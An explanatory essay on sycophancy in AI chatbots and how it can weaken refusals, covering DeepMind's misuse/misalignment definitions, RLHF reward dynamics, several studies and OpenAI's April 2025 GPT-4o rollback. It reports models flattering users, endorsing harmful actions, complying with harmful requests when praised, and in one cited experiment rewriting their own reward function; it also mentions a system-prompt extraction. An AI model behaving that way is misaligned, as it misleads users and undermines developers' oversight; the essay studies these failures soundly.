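# Sycophantic compliance with harmful requests: misuse, misalignment or both?

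## What do misuse, misalignment and sycophancy mean?

In research on AI chatbots, sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour the user's approval over accuracy, independent judgement or the user's own interests. Most of the research concerns fairly mild cases, such as a chatbot dropping a correct answer because the user objected, or praising a business plan that will lose money. The tendency may matter more when a user asks for something dangerous. Developers train their models to decline such requests, which is called refusal training, but eagerness to please could weaken its effect. When it does, AI safety researchers have two terms for the resulting harm, misuse and misalignment, and both seem to apply.

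In an invented example, a man asks a chatbot to write an email that looks like it came from his old employer's payroll office, so that a former colleague will type her bank password into a page he controls. He says plainly that he wants her money, then adds that the chatbot has always understood him and that a good assistant would trust him. The chatbot thanks him for being so open and writes the email. When he makes the same request without the remark about trust, the chatbot declines. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) mentions a remark of this kind as a case where satisfying the user can conflict with independent judgement.

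From the man's side, this is ordinary fraud. He wanted to steal and used a chatbot to do it. But the developer never wanted a chatbot that gives in when complimented, and one without that weakness would not have written the email for him.

### DeepMind's risk areas

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published definitions of both words in April 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, lay out a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, and they group the ways it could do harm into four areas. Three of them matter here:

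- **Misuse:** a user intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Their example is a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Their example is a system whose confident answers survive human checking although the system "knows" that they are wrong.
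- **Mistake:** an AI system causes harm because it lacked a fact about the situation. An agent that runs a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance.

The remaining area, structural risk, covers harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, and that changing any one of them would not have prevented. It has little bearing on a conversation between one user and one chatbot.

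Under these definitions, the email to the colleague cannot be a mistake, because Shah and colleagues count harm as a mistake only if the user neither asked for it nor intended it. That leaves misuse and misalignment, which are both defined relative to what the *developer* wanted. DeepMind's public summary, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), is less clear about this. It describes misalignment as an AI system pursuing a goal that differs from "human intentions". The chatbot did exactly what one human intended, so a reader who had only the summary might conclude that a model which obeys its user is aligned by definition. The longer paper's definition is better to use because it allows for a model that pleases its user perfectly and is still misaligned.

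Shah and colleagues sort risks by who has bad intent, rather than by subject (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control), because they want each area to collect harms that respond to similar remedies, and the remedies for a bad human differ from those for a bad AI system. To counter misuse, a developer can train the model to refuse, monitor for suspicious users, restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted customers, and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. To counter misalignment, the developer tries to judge the model's outputs better during training, and then treats the finished model somewhat like an employee who may not be trustworthy, with limited permissions and close monitoring.

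Some tools help with misuse but not misalignment. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Samuel Albanie, one of the co-authors, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a company can check a customer's history in the outside world for evidence of what the customer intends. A record of earlier fraud would give a developer some evidence about the man with the email. A developer who suspects that the model is misaligned has no such outside history to check.

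This classification fits sycophancy a little awkwardly. In their overview diagram, Shah and colleagues list the key driver of misuse as a user who is an adversary, and the key driver of misalignment as an AI that is an adversary. "Adversary" is a strange word for a chatbot that goes along with people too readily. But their formal definition of misalignment doesn't require hostility, only that the system cause the harm "knowingly", a word they interpret very broadly.

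### What "knowingly" covers

Shah and colleagues say they use "knowingly" much more broadly than in everyday speech, where doing harm knowingly means being aware of it at the time. They include harm from a learned bias that works like an instinct, harm by a model that training has led to "honestly believe" that the harmful action is good, and harm that the model makes no attempt to hide.

Section 4.2 of their paper gives a more precise definition, which replaces the knowledge requirement with a test of what caused the harm. A model's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a cause of the harmful output that lies in the model or its training, and that the model could in principle predict. The model need not be able to put this cause into words. It counts if researchers could train a probe (a small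 classifier that reads the model's internal activity) to detect it. Shah and colleagues compare this to unconscious biases, which shape what people say even when they could not describe those biases.

An *extrinsic reason* lies in circumstances that the model was not told about. Their example is a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and has not mentioned it. The model could not have predicted the offence, so telling the joke is a mistake but does not make the model misaligned.

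A change to the email case shows the difference. Suppose the man had plausibly claimed that he worked in the company's security team and needed a sample email for a staff training drill. The chatbot would then have lacked the decisive information that he no longer worked there and wanted to rob someone, so the cause of the harm would lie largely outside the model. It would still be misuse, since he intended the harm. In the original case he hid nothing. If a compliment changed the outcome, the cause was the model's own sensitivity to compliments.

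As Shah and colleagues point out, this means that one can in principle judge whether a model is misaligned on a given input by examining the model alone, but judging misuse requires looking at the setting in which people use it. So the two questions about the email call for different evidence, one about the man and the other about the chatbot, and answering one question does not settle the other.

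There are three further facts about the DeepMind paper that any argument over sycophancy has to take into account.

Shah and colleagues list sycophancy as a form of misalignment, alongside deception and scheming, and work through a scenario involving it. In an experiment they cite, a user asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned either liking or disliking it, and the model's verdict matched the user's view 80% of the time. They offer two possible intrinsic reasons. The first is faulty training input, in that human raters gave better feedback to answers that matched their own views (the next section covers how training teaches a model to please). The second is flawed processing, in which part of the model infers how the user feels about the argument and this inference biases the assessment. Their scenario is about opinions and does not include a user who asks for help with a crime.

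They also say that their areas are not a categorisation, as they are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They expect many real scenarios to be mixtures. Their example is a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, and they would start to address such a case by combining the remedies from both areas. Filan raised another mixture in the interview, where one AI system asks a second for dangerous information. The first is misaligned, and someone might say that the second is being misused. The scheme also allows both labels to apply to the email.

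Shah and colleagues' plan covers only severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They exclude harms that happen regularly, and give a self-driving car crash as an example of one that is not severe enough. One stolen bank password is far less severe than the plan requires. But they say that the areas apply to harms from AI in general, so it is fair to use their vocabulary for everyday cases, though less fair to assume that they designed their remedies for those cases.

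### Kinds of sycophancy

"Sycophancy" is the least settled of the three words. In ordinary English it means insincere praise of someone powerful, for one's own gain. AI researchers have mostly dropped motive from the definition, because they can observe what a model writes but rarely an intention behind it. They still disagree about which behaviours count. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. But when they rated 24 specific behaviours, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Averaged over the whole group, the ratings were very stable (0.960), so the experts share an ordering of the behaviours but differ considerably on where in that ordering sycophancy begins.

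Ye and colleagues compare two sycophancy tests that rank the same model family in opposite ways. SycEval, which measures whether a model gives in to a user's factual objections, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. Both rankings may well be right, because the tests measure different behaviours. Interpreting a benchmark score therefore depends on knowing which behaviour was tested.

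For present purposes it helps to keep three behaviours apart.

In its narrowest sense, sycophancy means agreeing with a user's claim. For example, the user says that a historical date is wrong, and the model abandons the right answer. This is the classic case and by far the best studied. Early work on language models noted that they tend to repeat back a user's preferred answer, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) recounts a popular later definition, a tendency to match the user's beliefs over truthful responses. In Ye and colleagues' review, 44 of the 70 papers covered open capitulation on a checkable matter, while 11 covered open validation of a user's emotions.

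Validation is endorsing a user's belief, feeling or plan, whether or not the user asked for any action. There is often no fact to check, which makes it harder to tell when validation is sycophantic. Suppose a user writes that she is furious with her sister. It is ordinary courtesy for the model to reply that this sounds painful, but something has gone wrong if it concludes from one angry message that her sister is clearly abusing her, even though nobody can show that the claim is false. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-image; the response shifts towards that cue; and the shift compromises what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance because the model leaves a doubtful premise unexamined or omits a needed correction. Warmth, empathy and sincere agreement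 do not count by themselves. The only support for the rule so far is a 48-item pilot, but the third condition does seem to capture what separates kindness from flattery.

Existing definitions of sycophancy fit compliance with harmful requests poorly. The taxonomy that Ye and colleagues built from the literature has eight cells, which cover the user's positions and the user as a person, openly or by implication, but none covers providing something dangerous. Li and colleagues' third condition is also an awkward fit, because the man with the email holds no false belief about payroll offices that the chatbot should have corrected. It would strain the condition to argue that the chatbot accepted a bad premise, namely that good assistants trust people who announce a theft. Wang and colleagues, who define sycophancy as putting user agreement above independent judgement, do include harmful requests.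 These are one of the seven kinds of conflict they use to look for sycophancy inside models, along with false premises, emotional validation and bad plans. But when they measure outcomes, they rightly score flattery and validation separately from harmful compliance, since whether the two are correlated is an empirical question.

A conversation can also move from one behaviour to another. If the man had only described his scheme and the chatbot had called it clever, that would have been validation, but it became compliance when the chatbot wrote the email.

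Some evidence suggests that similar-looking agreement can come from different processes. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted a model to agree with people out of warmth, a wish for approval, or a desire to avoid conflict, across 948 social situations. A classifier that saw only the text told the results apart with 57.8% accuracy, while a probe of the model's internal activity separated them perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. Much of that internal difference came from the prompts themselves. When Jain and colleagues removed the prompts and let the situation alone supply the pressure, the probe's accuracy was still 96.7%, although it might then have been detecting differences between the situations. The result is a reason to be cautious about treating sycophancy as a single trait, but it probably doesn't show much more than that.

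### Sycophantic compliance

Sycophantic compliance occurs when a model helps with a harmful request because it is disposed to please, and would otherwise have refused. This excludes compliance that has other causes. A model that never learned to refuse fraud would write a fraudulent email for anyone, however politely or rudely they asked, because of a gap in its refusal training. A model that believed a false story about a security drill would have been deceived. Neither case requires any eagerness to please, though the transcripts might look much the same in all three, down to the friendly tone.

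The definition depends on what would have happened otherwise, so applying it requires a comparison. Wang and colleagues put 296 clearly harmful requests to a model in two forms. The *direct refusal rate* is the share the model declines when the requests are worded plainly. The *pressure refusal rate* is the share it declines when the same requests include expressions of praise, trust or disappointment and urge it to comply. If the pressure refusal rate is lower, some of the help depended on the pressure.

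That comparison is a good start, but it can overstate or understate the effect of sycophancy. The added text both flatters the model and tells it to comply, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a drop in refusals might partly reflect obedience to instructions. A model could also be so accommodating that it helps even when the user asks plainly. Its refusal rates would then be equally low with and without the added text, and the comparison would miss the disposition that caused both. To detect it, researchers have to keep the request the same, make the model more or less sycophantic, and count refusals again.

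Neither comparison requires showing that the model recognised the request as harmful. Wang and colleagues treat the idea that a model recognises the harm but answers anyway, to please the user, as a hypothesis that still needs its own test. In the invented exchange, we know the chatbot refuses without the compliment because that was part of the story. A real chat log records only what happened, so finding out what the model would have done without the compliment means running the request again without it on the same model, if the developer still has that model.

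## How does training teach a model to please its users?

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, involves no users and produces a *base model*, which can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a chatbot through post-training. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers, and then train it on people's judgements of its own answers. According to most explanations, this last step causes sycophancy.

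### From ratings to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer has the model write two or more answers to the same prompt and asks people which they prefer. People can't read every answer the model writes during training, so the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict raters' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. In the usual setup, the gap between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that a rater picks one over the other. Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

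The number then serves as a *reward signal* in training. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A simpler alternative is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, draws N answers from it and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers often use this to find out which kinds of answers training with a reward model would encourage.

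This procedure measures how much people like an answer, which is a decent but imperfect guide to how much it helps them. Suppose someone asks whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. She can rate an encouraging answer within a minute, but she won't learn whether the advice was good until a year or two after the developer has collected her rating. A model that learns to encourage people whether or not their plans are good is engaging in specification gaming, which means scoring well on a flawed training objective without doing what the designers wanted.

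### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A user asks a chatbot for a schedule for coming off his blood-pressure tablets without telling his doctor, and adds that he is sick of lectures. The chatbot could push back by explaining the danger and offering to help him raise the side effects with his doctor, or it could comply and write the schedule. The developer scores responses on a primary signal, which represents accuracy, safety and the user's interests, and on the user's approval. Pushing back scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on approval, while complying scores 0.4 and 0.9.

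If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total rewards are:

- **Pushing back:** 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w* = 0.8 − 0.5*w*
- **Complying:** 0.4(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.4 + 0.5*w*

Compliance earns the higher reward once *w* exceeds 0.4, because the two responses differ by 0.6 on approval and by only 0.4 on the primary signal. Approval can therefore decide the outcome while making up less than half of the reward.

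Training makes a higher-scoring response more likely, but not certain. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of training in which the final probability of a response is proportional to its probability in the starting model multiplied by exp(β × reward), where β is how hard the developer optimises. If β is 10 and the starting model is equally likely to push back or comply, the trained model's odds of complying are exp(10 × reward difference), where the reward difference is the reward for complying minus the reward for pushing back.

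| Weight on approval (*w*) | Reward for pushing back | Reward for complying | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 73% |

A developer might raise *w* from 0.2 to 0.5 only to make the chatbot more pleasant, but the resulting model would usually help this man stop his medication in secret.

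The result depends heavily on the equal starting odds. If refusal training had already brought compliance down to 1%, setting *w* to 0.5 would raise it only to about 2.7%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show more generally that optimisation amplifies a behaviour very little when the starting model almost always responds the same way. This is somewhat reassuring about flagrantly harmful requests, which a well-trained model declines nearly every time. But the amplification stays small only under moderate optimisation. With a divisor of 0.02 instead of 0.1, the same 1% would become about 60%.

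### Do raters favour agreement?

The example assumes that people give better ratings to answers that go along with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the classic study of this, analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train assistants to be helpful. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and the researchers then checked which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chance of being preferred, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6%.

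Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and, for each one, compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against a truthful answer. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions agreement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so flattery can't fully explain their choices. They had no internet access to check facts, and some of them probably couldn't tell which answer was right.

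Optimising against these scores had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to what users hoped to hear and to repeat their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N sampling with the same reward model, some kinds of sycophancy fell, though they would have fallen further with a reward model instructed to favour truthfulness. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. So the 2023 evidence supports the claim that human preferences contribute to sycophancy, but not that they are the whole cause.

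Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia offer a good explanation for the mixed effects, which is that the direction of change depends on the prompt. Under gentle optimisation, sycophancy on a prompt rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and otherwise falls. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As the theory predicted, best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts as N grew and reduced it on the others. A reward model can therefore make a chatbot more honest on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority. Averages are a less reliable guide under strong optimisation, because a few sycophantic answers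 with exceptionally high scores can outweigh the rest.

A rater might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. In their paper, they also conjecture that if shared mistakes are a large part of the problem, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They didn't test this, but ordinary users do rate answers to their own prompts when they give a thumbs-up, the kind of signal that figured in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

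These experiments concern agreement with factual errors. Whether the same pressure weakens refusals of harmful requests needs separate tests.

Some evidence also suggests that rewarding sycophancy could teach a model broader misbehaviour. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models through a sequence of environments that began with sycophancy and progressed to more serious specification gaming. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, known as reward tampering, without having been trained to do so. A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), reports that this happened less than 1% of the time in held-out environments, and that neither retraining the models on honest behaviour nor harmlessness training eliminated it. The review also notes that the sequence of environments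 was artificial and might not arise in normal development. The experiment shows that this kind of generalisation can happen, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary approval training would cause it.

### What users like

A rater with enough time can look up a fact, but advice about a quarrel with a friend is much harder to check, and flattering answers may be more tempting. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied *social sycophancy*, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. This is close to what was called validation in the previous section. Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal behavior.

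The Decoder, a technology news site, picked out a mild example. Someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors to such parks are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the user that "your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable" and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same study gives results for more serious cases. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told these posters that they weren't at fault 51% of the time. The models also replied to 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, including deception and self-harm. Among the replies that took a clear side, 47% endorsed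 the action. That's alarmingly high, but the users were only describing the actions and didn't ask for help in carrying them out.

Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophancy affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the one closest to ordinary use, which the preprint describes in detail, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

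This is the best direct evidence that users can approve of responses that don't benefit them, though the experiment measured only what people intended to do about a fairly minor conflict, and some of them may have been in the right. Even a 9% advantage in ratings can matter, because an optimiser can exploit a small advantage if it's consistent, as the exponential in the invented example shows. A developer that wants users to come back has little commercial reason to correct this.

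It's less clear whether these people noticed that the chatbot was flattering them. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies from 2022 to 2024 and found none that measured whether people perceived the responses as sycophantic. Only one study used human evaluators, who judged the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues argue that sycophancy is by definition an attempt to win human approval, so researchers who leave people out of their studies should use a more neutral term such as "agreeableness bias". Newer work has started to address this. Li and colleagues note, for instance, that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* is a psychometric measure that covers uncritical agreement and obsequiousness.

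The criticism is fair, and it matters for how training works as well as for terminology. Raters who notice flattery and dislike it will mark it down, so training should remove obvious flattery and leave flattery that passes for good judgement. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for quality, which could mean that they didn't notice the flattery or that they noticed and didn't mind. But perception can't be the final test of what counts as sycophancy, because people convinced by a flattering answer are poorly placed to report that it was flattering.

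### Is it just updating on what the user says?

A rival account holds that much apparent sycophancy has little to do with approval. A useful model has to revise its answers when a user supplies new information, and a user's opinion is also information, though often weak. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that when a model defers to a user's factual mistake, it is updating in this ordinary way but giving the user's word too much weight.

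In one experiment, four recent models, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and two from Anthropic's Claude 5 family, were given multiple-choice questions that they could already answer correctly, along with a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer. The source of the claim varied. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. If the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually sided with the source. However, the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

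Shapira, Cheng and Orgad then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. A model seeking approval should defer less when the user can't see its answer, but the user's mistake shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

On a set of questions where the suggested answer was right half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from credible sources in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Its apparent independence may partly reflect a general reluctance to change its answers. In two smaller open models, researchers zeroed 1,000 weights selected using only examples of sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

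For factual questions, the audience test seriously challenges the idea that the model wants to please, since it counts against a model that works out, case by case, who will judge it. It's a weaker challenge to the idea that training taught the model to please, because it doesn't count against a learned habit. A habit that approval ratings reinforced could persist when no user is watching, just as a waiter who learned to smile for tips may go on smiling at customers who never tip. The researchers also told the models in both conditions that their score depended only on factual correctness, which may have weakened any incentive to please.

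Comparing models before and after training gives better evidence of its role. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models from five families, from base models to released versions. When a wrong claim appeared in the prompt before the question, even the base models shifted towards it. The order in which different sources influenced them was much the same as for the released models, with a professor shifting their answers more than a stranger with a record of being wrong. This fits the updating account well, since no one had yet trained the base models to please anyone.

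By contrast, every post-trained model gave in to objections more often than its base model did. After a correct answer, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which gives no reason and suggests no alternative. The base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model still gave in more often when the researchers compared answers that it and its base model had held equally firmly. The released models gave in more than half the time on the answers they had held least firmly.

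The post-trained models also followed a user's claim more often when it came after their own answer. They followed "I think the answer is B" on 12–52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right when it came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply to their answer. In several model families, such replies made the models give up firmly held answers almost as often as shaky ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence should be least willing to give up its firmest answers.

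Their results also complicate the usual explanation that models learn this tendency from human feedback. Tülu 3 models gave in most often right after supervised fine-tuning, and later preference training reduced the tendency, while in OLMo 2 models it grew at every stage. So a model may learn to back down partly by imitating example conversations, before anyone has scored its answers for approval, though Yao and colleagues couldn't identify what in the training was responsible. They ran most of their tests on fairly small models, with multiple-choice questions and a single round of objection, and larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

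Together, the two studies suggest that updating explains a good part of factual sycophancy, and that post-training adds a readiness to back down that updating doesn't explain well. Neither study measured harmful compliance. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also looked for a shared mechanism between deference on facts and excessive validation, but found no consistent evidence of one. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that different kinds of social agreement depend on different circuits inside a model.

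The updating account is hardest to apply to the man who wanted the payroll email. His remark about trust gave the chatbot almost no new information about whether it should help him steal a password, whereas the false story about a security drill would have given it a relevant claim to weigh. An experiment on sycophantic compliance should therefore add praise or disappointment to a request without adding any excuse for it.

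## What went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025?

The best-known real case of approval training going wrong is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly found that the new version praised almost anything they told it, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) is a short apology with a brief diagnosis, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how the company trained and tested the model. Willison (2025), a software developer, had found the first post rather thin, but in a blog post with the same title as the second, he compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Outsiders can't check most of what OpenAI wrote, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed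 more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their account matches OpenAI's on most points and is more critical of the company on a few.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did little to announce it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the company said the update changed when ChatGPT saves memories about a user, improved its science and mathematics, and steered conversations towards "productive results". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it had better intelligence and personality but also admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for flattery.

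OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid introducing new faults.

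The system prompt may have been part of the problem. VentureBeat (2025) quoted Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as writing that the company had launched the update with a system message "that had unintended behavior effects". A hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the wording from before and after the fix. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) reported that the earlier wording he gave told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, while the later wording told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". This is only the hacker's claim, but it fits McLaughlin's remark. In its fuller post, OpenAI treats the prompt change as a quick way to limit the damage and looks for the cause in training.

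It's less clear which version OpenAI went back to. The company described it only as an earlier version with more balanced responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a version from late March, known internally as GG, and that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished also gives March, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives November 2024. March is probably right, since two newspapers with sources inside the company reported it.

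Both newspapers also describe the March version as sycophantic, and Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates. So the rollback removed the most extreme version of the behaviour, but ChatGPT was probably still sycophantic in the following months.

### Why training tipped towards flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's "early assessment" was that each change *may* have helped make the model sycophantic once it was combined with the others.

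One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this had likely amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

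This could happen without anyone deciding to care less about accuracy. In the invented blood-pressure example, two changes that each raised the weight on approval from 0.2 to 0.35 would pass when tested separately, but together they would raise it to 0.5 and make the dangerous answer score highest.

ChatGPT's memory lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

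The diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published the evidence that would establish it. The obvious test would be to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and see how much of the flattery disappeared. Neither post reports such a test or gives the weights on the different signals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries offer a simpler and more confident explanation, that teams at OpenAI examined what went into the update and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is close to the 29 April post, in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

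People involved told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had already used user approval to train updates to GPT-4o, by showing users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and training on their preferences. If so, this earlier training would help explain why the March version was also sycophantic, and the thumbs signal pushed GPT-4o further in the same direction.

### What the launch tests showed

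OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The first was its *offline evaluations*, which run a new model on fixed sets of prompts to measure things like mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results for this update generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. This gap was surprising because, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

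Experienced staff also talk to each new model before launch, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that the new version felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI did acknowledge that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the accounts don't flatly contradict each other. If the employees are right, though, the testers had noticed something more specific than a model that felt "slightly off".

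In A/B tests, however, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI runs these tests by giving a candidate model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of everyone else. Four employees told New York Times reporters that people preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against the unease of some experts. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

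The A/B tests were a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more approval from users, and the test results it looked at also included thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the tests. Cheng and colleagues' participants also gave higher ratings to the chatbot that told them they were right, so a good score from users can't rule out sycophancy and might be a result of it.

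### Safety tests built around malicious users

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, some of which can block a launch, and the update apparently passed them comfortably. OpenAI hasn't published the results, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the versions with the highest scores for intelligence and safety were the ones that reached A/B testing.

In its fuller post, OpenAI said that the safety evaluations that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". It also tested answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. It had some evaluations for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the tests that could block a launch were mainly tests for misuse, and most of the tests for misalignment could not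 block one. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

In a typical misuse test, testers ask a model for things its developer prohibits, and a grader checks whether the model supplied them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model that later replaced GPT-4o, describes such tests for hateful content and illicit advice. OpenAI's recent models scored close to perfect on the older, standard set.

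An ordinary user might tell a chatbot that she is leaving her job to trade shares with her children's university money, and ask it to say she's doing the right thing. She isn't malicious and hasn't asked for anything prohibited, so her message wouldn't appear in a set of harmful requests. If the chatbot replies that she is brave and should trust her instincts, a grader looking for illicit advice would find none. Refusing to talk to her would be no better, because she needs the chatbot to disagree with her. A test that counts refusals doesn't measure whether a model will do so.

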